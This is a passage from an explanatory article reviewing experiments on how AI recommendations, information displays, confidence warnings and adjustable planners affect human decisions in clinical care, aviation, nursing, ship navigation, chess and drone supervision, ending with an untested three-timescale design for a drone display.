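The wrong advice may have done some harm that these figures don't capture. In 26 decisions, the clinician had already chosen a wrong answer, and the recommendation then matched it. Some of those clinicians might have reconsidered if they had received no recommendation.

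These results conflict less with the pilot study than they seem to. The trauma display never gave a recommendation without information, and the clinicians had usually reasoned forward to a first answer before any recommendation appeared, so the advice served as a check. The most similar of the four pilot displays, the combined version, also did reasonably well. Neither study is evidence that a recommendation is useless to someone who has already thought about the problem.

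Information alone may have helped the clinicians who waited for it. With the information display, 65% of final answers chosen after the report ended were right, compared with 55% of those chosen while the report was still running. With no aid, about 55% were right in both periods. This pattern is only a hint, because people who wait may be more careful in general, or may wait longer in particular kinds of cases.

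Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the AI's recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. One doctor valued even wrong recommendations as a reason to stop and think, while a surgeon found it "discomfiting" to receive one that contradicted a decision. Some worried about the legal consequences of overruling the AI, which the simulation could not test.

### When a prediction overwhelms the evidence

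*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, run at Ohio State University. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses looked at past records of ten real patients and rated how concerned they were about each one. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

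All participants saw a chart of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions, an AI added the predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations that marked relevant data on the chart, or both. The researchers chose cases in which the AI's performance ranged from very good to mediocre to very bad.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an AI Frontiers article by the researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% presumably means the score could drop below zero, as it might if participants worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger.

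The midpoints of these ranges are a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If an AI were always at one extreme or the other, it would have to be at the good extreme about 64% of the time (108 ÷ 168) for the gains to match the losses. That isn't a demanding standard, but this rough calculation treats a missed emergency as no worse than a needless worry.

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its effect "roundly overwhelmed" any effect of the annotations.

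The screen therefore showed the evidence against the machine's conclusion, and the machine itself had marked it. This is a serious problem for designers who hope to prevent over-reliance by placing the facts beside the advice. Participants could read the red bar in a second, but to use the annotations they had to combine several measurements and then decide that the bar was wrong.

The prediction, like the pilots' red highlights, contained no instruction. But it left participants little to work out, because the number was an answer to almost exactly the question the researchers had asked them.

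Annotations alone also carried some risk. Morey and colleagues report that all three forms of AI help improved performance when the AI was most correct and worsened it when the AI was most misleading. A machine that marks the wrong measurements can mislead people even if it states no conclusion, although predictions had a much stronger effect in this study.

### Why the results differ

The word "information" covers different kinds of help in these studies, and so does "recommendation".

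| Study | Participants | How good the advice was | What the information aid added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars landing | Lay people | Right 100% or 60% of the time | Facts that other participants couldn't see |
| Diversions | Airline pilots | Acceptable twice, then a trap | Highlights on facts that everyone could see, and time to prepare |
| Trauma care | Clinicians | Right 75% of the time | A summary of a report that everyone heard |
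| Patient monitoring | Mostly nursing students | Varied on purpose from very good to very bad | Annotations on data that everyone could see |

Only the Mars studies gave one group facts that the others lacked, and those facts showed when the computer would fail, so it isn't surprising that they helped. In the other three, the information aids mostly reorganised or emphasised facts that people already had, which left less room for improvement. A drone supervisor would probably gain more from a new video feed than from a brighter border around an existing one.

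In the Mars experiment, information made no difference to the final decisions when the computer was perfect, but it was useful when the computer was wrong 40% of the time. Average reliability can also be misleading. The pilots' system gave two good recommendations out of three, but it failed in a situation where its makers had omitted the most important factor. A higher average on routine diversions would not have fixed that.

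Experts may have relevant knowledge that the AI lacks. The pilots could have recalled that when an airport closes, traffic diverts to nearby ones, whereas the lay people had only the information on the screen. But experts don't always use what they know or benefit from good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve the performance of professional radiologists on average.

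Explanations may also affect experts and novices differently. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as evidence. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study of primary care doctors and lay people diagnosing skin lesions, in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good. This is a reason to be cautious about the Mars studies, where explanations raised the accuracy of complete beginners.

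The Mars participants could study the conditions for as long as they liked, whereas the trauma clinicians had about two minutes. In around half of their decisions, the clinicians chose a first answer before hearing the physical examination results. Neither information nor advice can help once someone has made a decision and won't revisit it. Whether a machine should give its advice earlier is a separate design question. Columbia's researchers found that even experienced clinicians deferred to the advice more when they saw it first.

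**Sample size.** The nursing study had 462 participants and the diversion study had eight per display. A large sample of students can measure an average effect precisely without showing that experts would behave the same way, while a small sample of experts gives only an imprecise estimate for experts. If recommendations misled 75% of pilots in a case like the Hamburg closure and hints misled 50%, an experiment would need nearly 60 pilots per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Zhang and colleagues paid their pilots 150 euros each, so two groups of that size would cost about 17,000 euros in fees, and recruiting that many pilots would probably be harder than paying them.

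## Designs that combine understanding and options

A display can both build understanding and offer options. The airline pilots who had continuous hints as well as recommendations avoided the trap at Hanover more often than those who had only recommendations, but there were so few pilots that the difference could be chance. The order in which the two kinds of help appear and the information shown with each plan probably both matter. Researchers have tried several combinations, and most of them require more time or effort from the operator.

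### Options after a first judgment

One simple design hides the machine's options until the operator has formed a view of the situation. A supervisor who has already watched drone 4's video and decided that the "person" is a ball will see at once that all three replacement plans are based on there being a person.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this idea on 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient they thought was highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and offered four ranked replacements for one of them. In a quarter of the meals it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so all four options replaced the wrong ingredient, much like the menu for drone 4.

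Some participants saw the options immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The researchers pooled the results for these three kinds of delay, which did not differ significantly.

| Measure | No AI | Options at once | Options delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
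| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Delaying the options cut over-reliance by a quarter, but it brought no overall gain, and people still did much worse with wrong advice than with no AI. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with the delay and 72% without it, so the delay also made them ignore some good advice.

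Participants rated the delayed versions as significantly more complex. Those who most liked and trusted their version tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A designer who chose between these displays based on users' preferences could easily choose the more dangerous one.

Forming a view first also makes people reluctant to change it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten sets of data on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person's own judgment was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13%, the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. The net gain from advice was therefore about 4.5 percentage points:

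0.21 × 0.34 − 0.13 × 0.20 ≈ 0.045

Always accepting the AI's answer would have gained 8 points (21 − 13), because this AI was more accurate than the people it advised. The trauma clinicians also tended to keep their first answers.

Berger and colleagues propose bringing in a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, whenever the first person and the AI disagree. By their calculations, this was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points on average. But it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases and let through more of the AI's mistakes. It might suit a team reviewing fixed targets, but an operator supervising six drones alone has no second person to consult.

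Thinking first also takes time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared recommendations with a "hypothesis-driven" aid, which helps people test their own ideas against the evidence. People were no more accurate with the hypothesis-driven aid, and they took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds with recommendations. However, recommendations made people more willing to give a positive answer, while the hypothesis-driven aid did not significantly change how much evidence they required. The extra 20 seconds or so is a third of the veto window on the ship with one incoming missile.

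The interruption may matter more than the delay. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists and suggests that AI help may be most useful when it disrupts people's thinking least.

### Trust, but verify

People would lose less by forming a view first if they knew when to abandon it. *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays* (St. John, Manes and Osga, 2002) proposed that an options display should show when its advice is likely to be unreliable. In its example, software would work out and score a plan for each of several naval aircraft, and an officer would choose which one should intercept an unknown intruder.

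The display would warn the officer about missing sensor data and about conditions the programmers had not planned for. It would also allow checks at several levels of detail, so a busy officer could glance at the scores, while one with more time or more doubts could examine the data behind them.

Interviews with four former Navy specialists produced 14 factors that matter in an interception. The software combined some of these into four scores, for range, weapons, fuel and the availability of a refuelling tanker, but left out others such as the pilot's skill and the aircraft's condition. Officers could add those as electronic sticky notes, for example "Inexperienced pilot".

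A note like that might have helped the airline pilots who chose Hanover. As they made their choice, the words "traffic not considered" beside the airport's name would have reminded them what the system had left out.

St. John and colleagues sketched four layouts and rated them themselves, but did not test the design on users. They slightly preferred a table of plans laid over the map. They left warnings about missing and unreliable data, which were central to the idea, for future work.

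Later evidence supports the idea, at least for accurate warnings. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people each received advice from one of five versions of an AI. Four versions were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's final accuracy rose from 67% with the least informative confidence to 78% with the most informative. The fifth version was right only 55% of the time, yet people who used it also reached 78%, presumably because its confidence helped them judge when to ignore it.

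A machine that is wrong more often can therefore be just as useful if people can tell when it is wrong. But a warning works only for failures that a person or a system can predict, and the drone that reported mist in clear air did so confidently.

### Planners with adjustable goals

A supervisor may distrust a plan because the software is pursuing the wrong goal, even if all its data are correct. One remedy is to let the supervisor change the goal and have the software plan again. This differs from asking people to invent plans, which overloaded the students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment.

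Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this at MIT in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012). Thirty people each controlled four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles steered themselves and could swap tasks without permission, so participants were on the loop for those actions, but they were in the loop for new schedules and every weapon launch.

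The planner could pursue five goals: covering a large area, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten people had a planner with fixed goals. Another ten could select one goal at a time, and the last ten could select any combination. A selected goal had a weight of 1 and most unselected goals had a weight of 0.05.

Those weights make a big difference to which plan comes out on top. Suppose, with invented scores, that plan A covers a lot of ground but loses track of most targets, while plan B is more balanced:

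| Plan | Area covered | Targets tracked | Total if only area is selected | Total if both are selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 1.30 |

People who could select only one goal at a time changed it an average of 28.3 times in a 20-minute mission, compared with 12.4 times for people who could combine goals. Those limited to one goal seem to have followed roughly the same pattern, in which they got plan A, noticed that targets were escaping, switched to tracking, and then noticed that nobody was searching.

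Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the three groups. People who could combine goals had the best situation awareness. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than the single-goal group, and were better than the fixed-goal group at correcting the labels of unknown targets after new intelligence arrived. They also rated their own performance and confidence highest. Managing the goals did not measurably add to their workload, and Clare and colleagues think it kept them engaged.

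The single-goal planner's one advantage was that people using it found the most new targets in the first five minutes when their orders were simply to find them. But three of its ten users also destroyed hostile targets while the rules forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. If the type of planner made no difference, all three would still end up in the same group by chance about 9% of the time, so this is a warning sign but not proof.

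Combining goals therefore improved awareness and reduced fiddling, but it did not improve results. Better awareness might help a supervisor when the machine makes a serious mistake, but the experiment included no such mistakes. The vehicles' sensors never missed a target or reported a false one.

### Why this manoeuvre and not that one

Adjusting the goals doesn't tell the operator why the planner chose a particular plan. One of Clare's participants complained of having to "trick it into doing things". A contrastive explanation gives the reason by comparing the planner's choice with an alternative the operator might have expected. In the transparency model for robots and software agents, the reason for an action is level 2 information.

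In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built such explanations for a system that steers a ship around other vessels. The system gives every possible manoeuvre a penalty on each of several factors, including collision risk, compliance with navigation rules, and changes of course and speed, and proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The display then compares that manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as slowing down, and shows the factor on which the proposal has the greatest advantage.

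Showing one factor keeps the explanation short but makes it one-sided, because the design always leaves out any advantage of the alternative. Suppose a turn to starboard has a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 5 for the change of course, while slowing down has penalties of 6 and 3. The turn is chosen because its total is lower, 7 against 9. The explanation will include its lower collision risk but omit its larger change of course, even if the supervisor has a good reason to care about the course.

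In the study, published in April 2026, four experienced deck officers each watched videos of four encounters on a simulated ferry route and accepted or declined the manoeuvre proposed in each. They could pause and rewind the videos. Jose and colleagues call this supervision, but the officers were in the loop because the system waited for their approval.

All four officers accepted the proposals in the first two encounters, each with a single other vessel. In the third, with two vessels approaching head-on, three of them declined. They wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that the navigation rules would not normally allow, an option the system had not considered. The fourth officer said the comparison had made it easier to accept the proposal. One officer also declined the proposal in the last encounter.

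The officers generally liked the explanations and found the alternative useful, but were less sure that they had enough information to decide. Their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the plotted route was clear enough, while another thought the explanations could save time in encounters with several ships. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

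Four people's opinions can help improve a prototype, but they can't establish that it leads to better decisions. Nobody watched the encounters without explanations, and the system always had the exact positions of the other ships. The study therefore can't show whether a persuasive comparison would lead officers to accept a manoeuvre based on a false radar contact.

### Showing the limits of safe action

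Another approach shows what the operator can safely do and leaves the choice open. For drone 4, the map might shade every place the drone can reach without entering the no-fly zone or running out of battery. This display mainly helps the operator understand the situation, but it also shows the whole range of options instead of a list of three.

Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, compared this approach with a recommendation at Delft University of Technology. Eight helicopter pilots flew a simulator by hand between waypoints, avoiding bad weather and trying to save fuel. Each used three displays:

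- A plain map showed the helicopter, the waypoints and the weather.
- An advisory display added one recommended route.
- A limits display shaded every turning point that would keep the helicopter clear of known bad weather, with curves showing how much farther the pilot would have to fly.

The curves were ellipses. Turning anywhere on the first made the trip exactly one kilometre longer than the direct route, anywhere on the second two kilometres longer, and so on. A pilot could see at a glance that a turn to the left of a storm would be safe but would use an extra three kilometres' worth of fuel.

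The software behind the advisory and limits displays considered only routes with a single turn, so it missed a shortcut through a gap between two storms. It also ignored a new storm that appeared during the flight. The pilots could see both the gap and the new storm on all three displays.

| Situation | Best choice with plain map | Best choice with advisory display | Best choice with limits display |
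|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through a gap | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New storm | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The difference was statistically significant for the gap but not for the new storm. Since the limits display had the same blind spots as the advisory display, the better results probably came from leaving pilots to work out a route. The limits display was still no better than the plain map, and pilots said it was hard to learn and took a lot of effort. They were busy flying the helicopter, so a supervisor whose drones fly themselves might benefit more from the display.

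Recommendations had some benefits. On the course with no new storm, pilots with the advisory display never overestimated how far their fuel would take them, while those with the other displays did so four or five times. No pilot followed bad advice into a storm. Pilots corrected dangerous advice but accepted inefficient advice, often without realising it was inefficient.

Pilots preferred the advisory display overall, even when a new storm had made its route plainly wrong. Friesen and colleagues suggest that a wrong route still felt like a convenient starting point. Half the pilots followed the route's general direction and detoured around the storm, although passing it on the other side was shorter.

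### A signal to look closer

All these designs assume the operator is paying attention when the decision arrives. In the MIT experiment with four drones, the biggest delays came from problems nobody had noticed. A display could signal only that something important is happening and leave the rest to the operator.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a test of such signals by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, the software showed them the best move at critical moments, and in others it only marked those moments as critical.

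Both kinds of help were better than none. Players who received the best move made a better move at that moment, but they played worse and more slowly in the moves that followed, which Poulidis and colleagues call the "uncharted waters" effect. Players who received only the signal gained less immediately, but they thought harder and played better afterwards. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the signal alone, while weaker players got less.

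In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues identify another problem with recommending the best move. The move is best only if the player follows it with other strong moves, so a player who can't may do better with a simpler one. Similarly, a plan that requires a supervisor to redirect three drones at exactly the right moments may be worse in practice than one that redirects a single drone.

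Chess favours both kinds of help because the software is extremely accurate and can identify which moments matter. A player who sees a signal reserved for critical positions also learns that there is something to find. Supervisors would learn much less from a drone display that sounded an alert for every detection, and they would soon stop responding. The experiment also does not show what people do when the signal fails to appear at a critical moment, which may be the greater danger for someone who has learned to wait for it.

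### Six drones and three time limits

The right way for the drone display to combine these ideas when drone 4 turns east would depend on how much time the supervisor has. The three versions below are inferences from the evidence, and nobody has tested them.

| Time available | What appears first | Plans offered | If the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | An alert, the live video, and evidence for and against a person | Three or four, after the supervisor has judged the video | Drone 4 keeps following, and the alert repeats |
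| One minute | An alert, the clearest image and the best evidence against a person | Two at once, one for each reading of the image | Drone 4 hovers |
| Five seconds | A warning that names the danger | None, only a stop button | Drone 4 stops by itself |

Drone 4 has enough battery to follow the "person" for ten minutes and still finish its route. The supervisor first watches the video and selects "person", "not a person" or "can't tell". Only then does the system show plans, which depend on the answer. "Not a person" leads to plans for resuming the search, and "can't tell" leads to plans for a closer look, perhaps by drone 3 from another angle.

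If the supervisor and the machine disagree, the display shows the strongest evidence on each side, because people who have made up their minds tend to ignore good advice. Each plan comes with its main advantage and main drawback, which avoids the one-sidedness of the ship explanations. The supervisor can also change the goals, for example to save battery as well as cover ground. This might take three or four minutes, during which the other five drones get little attention.

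**One minute.** Drone 4 is about to fly behind a ridge and lose contact. Making the supervisor judge the video before seeing any plans could use up a large part of the minute, so the plans appear immediately, each tied to a diagnosis:

- If it is a person, drone 4 keeps following and drone 5 covers the abandoned route.
- If it is not a person, drone 4 returns to its route.

The supervisor can't choose a plan without also choosing what the object is, and if the object is a ball, the right answer is on the screen. The plans are unranked because ranking the options misled people in Rovira's battlefield experiment. The screen also shows, beside the image, one fact that counts against the machine's conclusion, such as an object height of 20 centimetres. If the minute runs out, drone 4 hovers on the near side of the ridge, where it can still receive commands.

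Drone 4 is 50 metres from the hospital's no-fly zone and flying towards it at 10 metres per second, so it will arrive in five seconds. Nobody can diagnose the problem and compare plans in that time, and a supervisor who is looking at drone 1 may not notice the warning. The drone should therefore stop by itself at a safe distance. The supervisor can press the button to stop it sooner, but will often be out of the loop when it stops.

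Once the drone is hovering, the supervisor has several minutes again and can use the first version of the display. The ship under missile attack can't pause, so a five-second display would probably have to recommend a single action, and the crew would have to know before the attack how reliable its recommendations were and what the ship would do if they didn't respond.

Switching between the versions requires an estimate of the time left, which the machine also makes. If it has misjudged the wind, the battery might last four minutes instead of ten, and a supervisor who spent the first three on the video would have only one left to choose a plan. Showing the estimate as a range, such as four to ten minutes, would give the supervisor a reason to start with the shorter display.
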